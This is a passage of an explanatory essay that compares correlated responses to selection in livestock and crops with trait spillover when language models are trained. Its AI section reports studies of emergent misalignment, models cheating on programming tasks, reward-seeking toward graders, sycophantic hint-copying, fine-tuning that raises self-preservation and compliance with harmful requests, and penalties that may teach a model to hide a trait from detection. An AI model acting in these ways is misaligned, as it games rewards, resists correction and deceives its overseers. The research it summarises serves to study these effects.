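Selection also enlarged the muscles faster than the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen. Fast-growing broilers became prone to sudden death and to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that follows heart failure. About 25 years ago, an estimated 17% to 35% of fast-growing birds had irregular heartbeats. When researchers gave such birds only about 60% of what they would have eaten, the share fell below 2%. The birds on restricted feed had the same genes for growth, so much of the heart trouble must come from growing fast and not from a separate effect of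 the genes.

Farmers also restrict feed for the parents of broiler chicks, which live for more than a year and have the same inherited appetite as broilers. *25-Hydroxycholecalciferol Improves Cardiac Metabolic Adaption, Mitochondrial Biogenetics, and Redox Status* reports that farmers commonly do this throughout the birds' lives to prevent heart disease and keep them laying. According to Riber and Wurtz, the restriction can leave the birds chronically hungry and frustrated.

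Breeders have reversed some of the damage. They selected against tibial dyschondroplasia, a cartilage defect in the leg bone, and it became less common while broilers went on growing fast. Selection against ascites also seems to have worked, since the high rates come from older studies. In most of the studies that Riber and Wurtz review, faster-growing types still walk worse. A Danish study from 2026, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. But it examined birds that had died or been killed on the farm, so its results are a poor guide to how the living birds walked.

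### The stress gene in lean pigs

In pigs, much of the harm comes from a single mutation that causes porcine stress syndrome. Affected pigs can overheat, stiffen and die when they are transported or mixed with unfamiliar pigs, and their meat is often pale, soft and wet. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) links the syndrome to selection for fast-growing, lean pigs with large muscles.

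In 1991 Junichi Fujii and colleagues traced the syndrome to a change of one DNA letter in the gene RYR1, which controls the release of calcium inside muscle cells. They found the same mutation in five lean, heavily muscled breeds. A pig needs two copies to develop the full syndrome, but one copy makes its carcass somewhat leaner. Breeders who chose the leanest pigs were therefore choosing healthy-looking carriers.

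Rejecting the pigs that fell ill did little to counter this. When researchers tested more than 10,000 breeding pigs in the early 1990s, about one in five had a single copy of the mutation and about one in a hundred had two, so the visibly affected pigs, those with two copies, held only about a tenth of all the copies. The DNA test also identified the carriers, which let breeders remove the mutation or choose where to keep it. Dairy breeders could not solve their fertility problem by testing for one mutation, because fertility depends on many genes with small effects.

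### Hens that harmed their cage-mates

A laying hen's output depends partly on the hens she lives with. A hen that takes food from her cage-mates or injures them may lay more eggs herself, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers can end up with more aggressive birds. Each hen's egg count is accurate, but it doesn't include the harm she does to the others.

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried scoring whole cages instead. His 1996 paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a line of White Leghorns that he began selecting in 1982. He housed each sire's daughters together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth. Over the same period, production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed, mostly because more hens survived.

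These figures are imperfect evidence. Muir kept his unselected control hens in single cages, where 9.1% died, so they cannot show how much deaths in group cages would have varied from year to year without selection. His criterion included survival as well as egg production, so part of the improvement was a direct response to selection. In a companion experiment, he and James Craig put hens from several strains in cages of twelve. Nearly nine in ten died in a commercial strain that breeders had selected individually, compared with one in five in Muir's line. The two strains had different ancestors, so the gap may not be entirely due to the method of selection. Even so, a drop in mortality from 68% to 9% within two generations, with no loss of egg production, is hard to attribute to anything but the new way of scoring.

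### Tomatoes that ripen evenly

For about seventy years, tomato breeders favoured plants whose unripe fruit is pale green all over. Older varieties have dark green shoulders, which make it harder for growers to judge when a crop is ready to pick. In 2012 Ann Powell and colleagues reported in *Science* that the uniform colour comes from a disabled gene, SlGLK2. The working gene promotes the development of chloroplasts, the parts of a plant cell that capture light and make sugar.

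The researchers then raised the activity of this gene, or a closely related one, in tomato plants. The unripe fruit turned darker, and the ripe fruit contained more sugar and more carotenoids, the pigments that make tomatoes red. Suppressing the gene produced pale fruit again. Because the researchers altered the gene directly, the experiment shows that one gene affects both colour and quality, which the Holstein comparison could not establish. It does not show that breeders ruined the taste of tomatoes with this one choice, because a tomato gets most of its sugar from the leaves and breeders were also selecting for yield and firmness.

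### The farm-fox experiment

The most famous and most disputed correlated responses come from an experiment on foxes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia to find out how wild animals were domesticated. He started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut selected the foxes only for how they behaved towards people. Within a few decades, many of the foxes wagged their tails at visitors and sought their attention.

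The foxes' bodies seemed to have changed too. In 1999 Trut reported that 12.4% of the tame foxes had a white patch on the head, compared with 0.7% of unselected farm foxes, and that 9.4% had curled tails, compared with 0.8%. Floppy ears, which feature in most retellings, were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Belyaev proposed that selecting for tameness had altered genes that regulate hormones and development, with effects all over the body. Many biologists took the foxes as the best evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appear together whenever a species becomes tame.

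In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected that many of these traits were older than the experiment. The Soviet farm foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island, in Canada, had been breeding since the late nineteenth century. Photographs and records from the early twentieth century show Canadian farm foxes that had white patches or were friendly with people. The researchers also argued that there is no good evidence of the supposed syndrome in most domestic species.

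Trut and other defenders of the experiment replied the same year. They argued that a friendly fox on a Canadian farm was not comparable to a population that inherited its tameness, and that the important question was how much more common the traits had become under selection.

The defenders are right that the traits' older origins do not rule out a correlated response. Selection mostly works on existing variants, and the 1999 figures compare the tame foxes with other farm foxes, which shared much of the same Canadian ancestry. But the older origins do mean that selection for tameness did not create the traits, and they make chance a more plausible explanation. A variant carried by a few of the 130 founders could have spread because those founders happened to leave many descendants. With a single tame line, researchers cannot distinguish this from a genetic correlation. They would need several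 separate lines selected for tameness. If white patches became common in all of them, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

There is firmer evidence that selecting for one behaviour changes others. In *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, Rauw, Johnson and colleagues (2017) report that mink selected for a confident reaction to people also became more exploratory in several other situations than mink selected for fearfulness. Mice selected for voluntary wheel-running took more risks with unfamiliar objects than an unselected line.

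### Why breeders did not see the changes coming

Often nobody was measuring the trait that changed. The United States had no genetic evaluation of cow fertility until 2003, decades after fertility began to decline. van Marle-Köster and Visser note that recording schemes favour traits that are cheap and easy to record, such as growth, which also tend to respond fastest to selection. Health and behaviour cost more to record, so they were missing from both the selection index and the data that could have revealed the changes.

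The Lenape potato is a more abrupt example. American breeders released it in 1967 because it made excellent crisps. They had tested its frying quality thoroughly, but not its levels of glycoalkaloids, bitter natural toxins that protect the plant from pests. They withdrew it in 1970 after tests showed that these levels were high.

Even a breeder who has measured both the selected trait and the unselected one may have tested the animals in conditions unlike those of the commercial herd. Raidan, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Selection of performance-tested young bulls and indirect responses in commercial beef cattle*, analysed growth tests of 33,013 young Nellore bulls in Brazil. For bulls tested on pasture, genes for faster growth were associated with earlier first calving in commercial heifers, which also lived on pasture. The genetic correlation had a 90% interval from −0.48 to −0.06.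 For bulls tested in feedlots, the interval ran from −0.29 to 0.10, which gave no clear reason to expect a change in calving age. The intervals overlap, and there were only a third as many feedlot bulls, so the true correlations may differ less than the estimates do.

Selection itself can also change a genetic correlation. The formula uses the same correlation whichever trait the breeder selects on, but experiments often give different estimates depending on which trait was selected. In 1966 B. B. Bohren, W. G. Hill and Alan Robertson showed how this can happen. Selection changes the frequencies of gene variants, and a variant contributes most to the variation when its frequency is near 50%. As the frequencies change, genes that move both traits in the same direction may come to account for less of the variation, and genes that move them in opposite directions for more.

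To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose traits X and Y depend on two equally large sets of genes, all with effects of the same size. In the first set, the variants that raise both traits each have a frequency of 50%. In the second, the variants that raise X and lower Y each have a frequency of 20%. The genetic correlation between X and Y is then 0.22. The table shows what happens if a breeder selects on one trait until the variants that raise both traits reach 70%.

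| | Variants that raise X and lower Y | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 20% | 0.22 |
| After selecting for X | 37% | −0.05 |
| After selecting for Y | 10% | 0.41 |

Over the whole period, selecting for Y raises X about three times as much as selecting for X raises Y. A breeder who selected for X would start with a mildly helpful correlation and end with a slightly harmful one. The breeder could not have foreseen this from the original estimate of 0.22, because many other combinations of genes produce the same figure. Bohren, Hill and Robertson concluded that nobody can predict correlated responses accurately over many generations without knowing which genes make up the correlation. They expected such predictions to be much less reliable than predictions for the selected trait.

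The two responses sometimes match. Rauw and colleagues describe one experiment in which mice selected for attacking quickly also built more nests, and another in which mice selected for nest-building became more aggressive.

Breeders can guard against a shifting correlation by re-estimating it every few generations, although the results can be hard to interpret. In 2003, VanRaden and Seykora estimated the genetic correlation between protein yield and pregnancy rate at −0.34. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites an estimate of −0.18 from 2014. The correlation may have weakened after breeders began selecting for both traits, but the estimates also come from different data and probably different methods.

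### Whether every gain has a cost elsewhere

One theory holds that harmful side effects are more or less inevitable because an animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients. Whatever it uses for milk or muscle is unavailable for reproduction, repair or fighting disease. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (Rauw, 2012) describes a version that R. G. Beilharz and colleagues developed. In their account, natural selection improves a population until its members use all the resources in their environment as efficiently as they can. After that, a breeder can increase one function only by taking resources from another.

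The theory has some physiological support. Fever raises an animal's energy use by 7% to 15% for each degree Celsius of added body temperature, and great tits that mounted an immune response used nearly 9% more energy at rest. Rauw also notes that broilers, pigs and dairy cattle all developed behavioural, physiological or immune problems as their production rose. If production draws on the same limited energy as an animal's other functions, that would explain why such different species developed similar problems.

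The theory explains some of the cases in this section poorly. Stress-prone pigs have faulty calcium release, not a shortage of energy, and a white patch saves a fox no resources. If broilers' hearts failed for lack of resources, as the simplest form of the theory implies, extra food should help, but their hearts do better when the birds eat less. A defender could reasonably answer that the problem is how the bird divides its resources, not the total, but this makes the theory harder to test.

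Traits that compete can also improve together. Muir's hens laid more eggs and lived longer, perhaps because they no longer lost energy to fighting and injuries. Ma and colleagues describe 160 daughters of one Holstein bull. These cows gave a lot of milk and had healthier udders, higher pregnancy rates and fewer calving problems than other modern cows. Cattle with an inactive myostatin gene have very large muscles, but also difficult births and weaker calves. Van Marle-Köster and Visser cite a study that found none of these problems in sheep with callipyge, a different gene for heavy muscling, although their meat was tougher.

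The genetic correlations support the same conclusion. The correlation between milk and pregnancy rate is −0.35, so breeding values for milk account for only about 12% of the variation in breeding values for fertility. The remaining 88% leaves breeders ample room to find bulls that improve both, as long as they record both. The trade-off is that milk yield will improve more slowly than if they selected on milk alone. Under the current index, USDA expects the average Holstein's genetic merit to rise over a decade by about 700 kg of milk, 2.2 percentage points in cow conception rate and almost eight months of productive life.

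## Unrewarded traits that change in trained models

Training a language model for one behaviour can change others that nobody selected for. This spillover is the counterpart of a correlated response in livestock. Developers can study it more directly than breeders can, because they can train copies of the same model in different ways, compare them within days and read every answer that the filter kept.

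### Co-occurrence and generalisation

Spillover can happen when high-scoring answers also tend to have some other trait. If correct solutions to math problems are usually longer than wrong ones, a filter that keeps correct solutions will mostly keep long ones, and the model will learn to write at length. A developer can measure this before training by comparing how common the trait is in the kept answers and in the whole candidate pool.

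Spillover can also happen through generalisation, when training on some prompts changes the answers to others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this in RL. For a single training answer, j, it reduces to roughly

Δ log π(i) ≈ η × A_j × K_ij

Here π(i) is the probability of answer i to some other prompt, η is the size of the training step, and A_j is how far answer j scored above average. K_ij measures how much more likely answer i becomes when the weights change to make answer j more likely. If K_ij were zero for all answers to different prompts, the model would learn nothing beyond the prompts it trained on. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so K_ij is usually not zero, and answer i can become more common even though no reward model scored it.

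The best-known example of generalisation is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. The training examples contained no such answers, so co-occurrence cannot explain them. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later found broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL. A reward filter could select for the same kind of cheating if models could pass its tests without solving the task.

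Co-occurrence resembles linkage disequilibrium between neighbouring genes. Generalisation resembles pleiotropy in a single gene, because one change to the weights affects many answers. A developer can remove a co-occurrence by changing what the filter keeps, for instance by keeping equal numbers of long and short correct answers, but this will not help if the same weights produce both behaviours.

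The comparison with breeding fails in two respects. Recombination gradually separates linked genes without any effort from the breeder, whereas a model trains on whole answers and learns whatever combination of traits they contain. A gene also has the same effects whatever the breeder's reason for selecting it, while the effect of a training answer depends on the prompt before it. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which developers rewrite the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. The model still trains on bad answers, but it becomes less misaligned in other contexts than it would with the original prompts. One proposed explanation is that a bad answer is less surprising when the prompt requests it, so training changes the model less.

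### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues use the term trait hitchhiking for any change in a trait the reward does not target that happens because training made some answers more likely and others less likely. The term covers both co-occurrence and generalisation, because their measure uses the actual change in each answer's probability, whatever caused it. They compared the covariance term of the Price equation with measured changes in a simulation and in two language models.

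The simulated model was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each prompt had its own entries, so nothing could generalise from one prompt to another. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. During 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The formulas imply that the effect can be large. Suppose 5% of answers have the trait at first, and the underlying tendency to have it has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If training ended with the model always giving the best answer to each prompt, about 20% of its answers would have the trait. If 50% had it at first, about 83% would have it at the end.

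In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and came with a hint, such as a statement that someone else had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control group had no hints. To measure how far the hints swayed the model, they gave it 512 other questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint, and counted how often its answer followed the change.

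The models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, ended up almost unaffected by wrong hints. With more accurate hints, some models came to follow nearly every wrong one. This happened in one of three runs at 50% accuracy and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. Averaged over the three runs, the change implied by the covariance term was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the hints) to 1 (always copying them).

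Copying a hint was a way to earn rewards, although Soubki and colleagues present it as sycophancy that the reward did not target. With four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time, so copying earns more reward than guessing only when more than 25% of the hints are correct. Copying became common only in those conditions. The result is therefore closer to selecting on a flawed indicator than to the simulation, in which the trait had no effect on the reward. The outcomes also varied between models. When 75% of the hints were correct, two models copied almost all of them and the third did not, although all three had the same kind of questions and the same reward. A developer who had trained only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

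The last experiment used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics and followed 15 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features. Before training, five of these had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers (about 0.26), five had the strongest negative correlations (about −0.38), and five had correlations close to zero. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, so a given text always produced the same feature values, and any change in the averages had to come from the model writing different text.

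Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell. Most of this change happened within about the first five updates, but accuracy kept improving afterward. The covariance term had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change from one update to the next, roughly as expected for an identity. The correlation before training is more useful to developers, because it usually indicated which way a feature would move, though not how far.

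Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for each answer that has an unwanted trait, but they did not test this. A breeder would call the penalty a negative index weight. The trait can keep rising if the penalty is too small, as in van der Werf's cattle example. A penalty can also teach a model to hide the trait from whatever detects it, which may have happened in Google's accidental experiment with written reasoning.

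### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

If a trait spreads partly through generalisation, the mix of training tasks should affect which traits spread. Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures behind a change in how often a model shows a trait, which they verified on several RL set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment over tricks that work in only one. Reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward and do that, would be one such general strategy.

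A simple calculation shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a model has a different trick for each kind of task, plus one general strategy that gets the same reward but is initially 1,000 times rarer than any of the tricks. Suppose that a strategy reinforced by every update would become e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely relative to unrewarded behaviour. With one kind of task, both grow at the same rate, so the trick stays 1,000 times as common. With m kinds of task, every update reinforces the general strategy but only 1/m of them reinforce each trick, so the ratio of the general strategy to a trick becomes 0.001 × exp(10 × (1 − 1/m)). This ratio is 0.15 with two kinds of task, 1.8 with four and 8.1 with ten.

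This depends on the general strategy carrying over completely from one kind of task to another. If reward-seeking in programming made the model no more likely to seek rewards in mathematics, varied training would give reward-seeking no advantage. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking can also start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs. Plant breeders see a similar effect when they test varieties at many sites, which favours plants that do reasonably well everywhere over plants that excel in one kind of soil.

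The evidence that real models become reward-seekers is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (July 2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run. They fine-tuned each version on invented documents that described what its grader preferred and what someone else, such as its users, preferred instead. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that this effect did not appear in an attempted replication on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL.

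The failed replication suggests that RL does not always produce reward-seeking, but it is weak evidence against the framework. Olmo 3 and o3 are different models trained differently, and neither experiment varied the number of task types while holding compute constant. A direct test would do that with copies of one model and measure how strongly each copy favoured its grader.

### A matrix of spillovers between 24 traits

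Hunter and colleagues produced the closest equivalent to a genetic correlation matrix for language models. They raised 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking, sycophancy and caring about animals, one at a time in three models. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has not been trained to act as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

The researchers used up to four methods on each model: instructing it in a system prompt (a developer's standing instruction to a model), putting eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning it on 50 examples, and running GRPO with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. A separate language model then scored the results on all 24 traits. The researchers converted these scores to log-odds, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale, and measured every change in standard deviations.

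In 216 of the 240 runs, the target trait moved by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. In a typical successful run, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the target. Stronger training on the target changed the other traits more.

Breeders can turn figures like these into a genetic correlation if they select one line on trait X and another on trait Y. The standard formula is

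r_G² = (CR_X / R_X) × (CR_Y / R_Y)

where R_X is how much X changes under selection on X, and CR_X is how much it changes under selection on Y. If both ratios were 0.27, the median in the experiment, the correlation would be 0.27 in size, somewhat weaker than the −0.35 between milk yield and pregnancy rate in Holsteins. The true average is probably lower. Hunter and colleagues ignored the direction of the changes when averaging them, so random errors push the average up, and they ran each combination only once.

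They then tested how well various forecasts predicted the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured effects, where 1 means the forecast ranked the effects in the correct order.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
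| GRPO on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

The best forecast of how a model's unrewarded traits would change came from running the same experiment on other models. A developer could therefore try a training set on a small model before using it on a large one. However, all three models trained on the same 50 examples for each trait, so some of the agreement may come from the examples rather than from similarity between the models. The examples were answers written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an answer written to show cooperation also has a tone, a length and a set of opinions that the models could learn. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model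 on neutral data from three other models. It moved towards the traits of two of those models, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but for the third the correlation was no better than chance.

Much of the spillover was the same whichever trait the researchers trained. Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. These changes closely resembled a return to the base version, with a rank correlation of 0.88, so fine-tuning may partly have undone the training that made the model an assistant. Hunter and colleagues call this shared shift drift, though it has a consistent direction, unlike the random drift that geneticists study. They also fine-tuned each model on data meant to elicit no particular trait, as a control similar to a breeder's unselected line. This control training moved Qwen3.5-9B's traits about half as far as typical spillover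 did.

Some harmless or desirable traits raised harmful ones. The table lists the largest such effects of fine-tuning, averaged over the three models.

| Trait trained | Harmful trait that rose | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Risk-taking | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
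| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Following moral rules | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

These effects had the same sign in all three models, but they are the largest from hundreds of pairs, so repeating the runs would probably give smaller figures. The shared shift also accounts for some of them. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, so only part of the 0.84 may be specific to cooperation. Whatever the cause, a user would be exposed to the whole change, and a developer who fine-tunes a safe model on harmless data can't assume that it will still refuse harmful requests.

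The spillover matrix is asymmetric, unlike a matrix of genetic correlations. The genetic correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, even when the long-term responses to selection are not. Under fine-tuning, how much training for one trait changed another was a poor guide to the reverse effect. For example, training for spitefulness changed a model's style of reasoning far more than training for that style changed its spitefulness. So if training a model to be power-seeking raises other traits, a developer cannot conclude that training for those traits would make a model power-seeking.

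GRPO's effects were much more symmetrical, with a rank correlation of 0.56, perhaps because GRPO trains a model on its own answers, which bring in no habits from another model. Iterated reward filtering also uses the model's own answers, but it trains on them by ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether its spillover would look more like GRPO's or like that of fine-tuning on another model's text. Those two patterns had a correlation of only 0.42, and nobody appears to have measured such a matrix for filtering.

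Breeders who cannot estimate every correlation often look for groups of traits that change together. Hunter and colleagues found the same three groups among 19 of the traits in all the models. One contained narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another had agreeableness and caring for the user at one end and punitiveness and spitefulness at the other. The third consisted mainly of honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Together, the groups accounted for about half the variation, so many changes could still be unexpected. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but training for cooperation made the models less agreeable and less caring towards the user.

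### The goblins in ChatGPT

Co-occurrence and generalisation both seem to have played a part in a verbal habit that OpenAI found in its own models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

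The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were mentioned nearly 80 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

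OpenAI then looked for the cause in its RL data by comparing answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words. This comparison measures co-occurrence, much as a breeder would compare selected animals with the rest of the herd. The reward gave higher scores to a playful style, and some of the most playful answers mentioned goblins, although nobody had decided to reward goblins.

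Co-occurrence explains the goblins in Nerdy responses, but OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions of the creatures during training with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In the equation for generalisation, Δ log π was almost the same with or without the instructions, so they did very little to confine the habit to Nerdy responses. The absolute rates still differed greatly. If goblins appeared in 8 of every 1,000 Nerdy responses and 0.1 of every 1,000 others, doubling both rates would give 16 and 0.2, and few users of the ordinary model would notice the increase.

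Reusing model outputs could then carry the habit into later models. OpenAI uses some of the answers a model writes during RL as fine-tuning data. If those answers mention goblins more often than before, the next model learns to do the same, and its own answers may also become training data. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

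OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and other creatures less because it no longer received the Nerdy instructions. The fall therefore doesn't show that the habit had left the weights. To deal with the habit itself, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, which Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

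This explanation has better evidence than the one for the GPT-4o sycophancy update, because OpenAI identified a particular reward and compared answers to the same task. OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without that reward, which would have been the strongest test. It is unclear how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from reused answers, because that model may also have been trained with the faulty reward. In breeding, too, a correlated response usually remains in the herd after selection stops, until breeders select against it.

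Mentions of goblins were easy to investigate because anyone can search for a word. OpenAI noted that the problem had not appeared as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric, and it took several model generations to trace. If the same reward had made answers slightly more overconfident, a word search would probably have missed it.

### Training for beneficial traits

Spillover can also be favourable, as when selecting dairy cows for longevity helped their fertility. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI researchers tested whether good behaviour generalises as broadly as emergent misalignment. They used RL to train a model on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, openness about its own thinking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The model also improved on several alignment tests outside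 its training scenarios.

OpenAI did not publish its scenarios or training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers to each prompt. The trained model scored higher on beneficial traits in subjects it had not been trained on and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker when they used the same training on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

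They suggest that their artificial training data may not have been good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve. Neither explanation has been tested separately. If the second is right, beneficial training will improve badly behaved models the most, and its success on one model will be weak evidence that it will work on the next.

Hunter and colleagues, by contrast, found that training for cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests. The results may differ because OpenAI used RL and rewarded several beneficial traits together, while Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 examples of a single trait. OpenAI's approach resembles a selection index, in which a trait is less likely to deteriorate if the score includes it. Cooperation may also be a poor trait to train alone, because a model can satisfy a judge of cooperation by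 agreeing to whatever the user asks.

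## How repeated selection uses up variation

Selection requires variation but also reduces it. Part of the loss appears at once and reverses within a few generations if the breeder stops selecting. The rest builds up slowly, and a closed herd can recover it only through new mutations.

### The fall in variance among selected parents

A breeder who keeps the best fifth of a herd keeps animals that are more alike than the whole herd was. For a normally distributed trait, the variance among the kept animals is 1 − k times the original variance, where

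k = i(i − t)

Here k = i(i − t), where i is the selection intensity and t is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the mean. To keep the top 20%, the breeder sets the cut-off at 0.84, which gives an intensity of 1.40. Then k = 1.40 × (1.40 − 0.84) = 0.78, so about 22% of the variance is left.

That figure applies to the score the breeder selects on. If the score has accuracy r, the variance of breeding values among the parents falls only to 1 − kr² of its original level. With an accuracy of 0.5, about 80% remains. A less accurate score slows progress but also uses up less variation.

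Selection makes animals genetically more alike even while most of the gene variants remain in the herd. Breeders call this loss of variation the Bulmer effect, after M. G. Bulmer, who analysed it in 1971. Dekkers explains it in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance* with two genes that vary independently before selection. An animal with a weak variant of one gene is usually selected only if it has a strong variant of the other. The two genes are therefore negatively correlated among the selected animals, and the combined effect of the two genes varies less from animal to animal.

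### How sexual reproduction restores variance

Recombination breaks up these correlations when the selected animals breed. In the standard model, a trait depends on a very large number of genes with tiny effects, and each calf inherits a random half of each parent's genes. This random sampling supplies half of the original variance in every generation, however strictly the breeder selected. The other half depends on how much the parents still differ:

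V_next = ½(1 − kr²)V_now + ½V_start

If breeders select with perfect accuracy and keep the top 20% of each sex, genetic variance falls to 61% of its starting level after one round. Over further rounds it settles at 1/(1 + k) of that starting level, or 56%, where k is the fraction of variance lost among the selected parents. At that point, reproduction restores as much variance each round as selection removes.

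A population that only copied its selected members would not regain variation this way. The table compares the two cases and shows two ways of calculating the effect of copying. In the third column, each new generation follows a bell curve with the same variance as the animals kept. In the last column, each new generation has exactly the same distribution as the animals kept, so three rounds amount to keeping the top 0.8% of the original population.

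| Round | Sexual reproduction | Copying, new bell curve | Copying, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 57% | 5% | 13% |
| 3 | 56% | 1% | 9% |

The often-used figure of 1% of the variance remaining after three rounds comes from cubing 0.22, and it holds only if the distribution becomes normal again after each round. More variance remains when the selected items are copied exactly, because their distribution has a long upper tail. Either way, most of the variation is gone by the second round.

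Dekkers works through a less extreme case, in which heritability is 0.5 and the breeder keeps the top 5%. Over five generations, the genetic variance falls from 100 to 73 and the response per generation from 14.6 to 11.5. When the breeder then starts choosing parents at random, the variance recovers to 87 after one generation and 99 after five.

More variance comes back when genes recombine more freely. *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability* (Bulmer, 1974) extended the theory to genes on the same chromosome. If half the variance is genetic at first and the breeder keeps the top 20%, then by Bulmer's formula the genetic variance eventually falls by about a quarter in a species with many chromosomes. It falls by more than half in fruit flies, which have few chromosomes and no recombination in males.

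### Chance losses and effective population size

Parents pass on a random sample of their gene variants, so variants become more or less common even without selection, a process called genetic drift. Walsh and Lynch (2000) give the variance of the change in one generation as x(1 − x)/(2Nₑ), where x is the frequency of a variant and Nₑ is the effective population size. A gene's contribution to the genetic variance is proportional to x(1 − x), and the expected value of x(1 − x) falls by that variance. Drift therefore removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of the variation per generation. If Nₑ is 50, the loss is 1% per generation, and about 61% of the variation is left after 50 generations.

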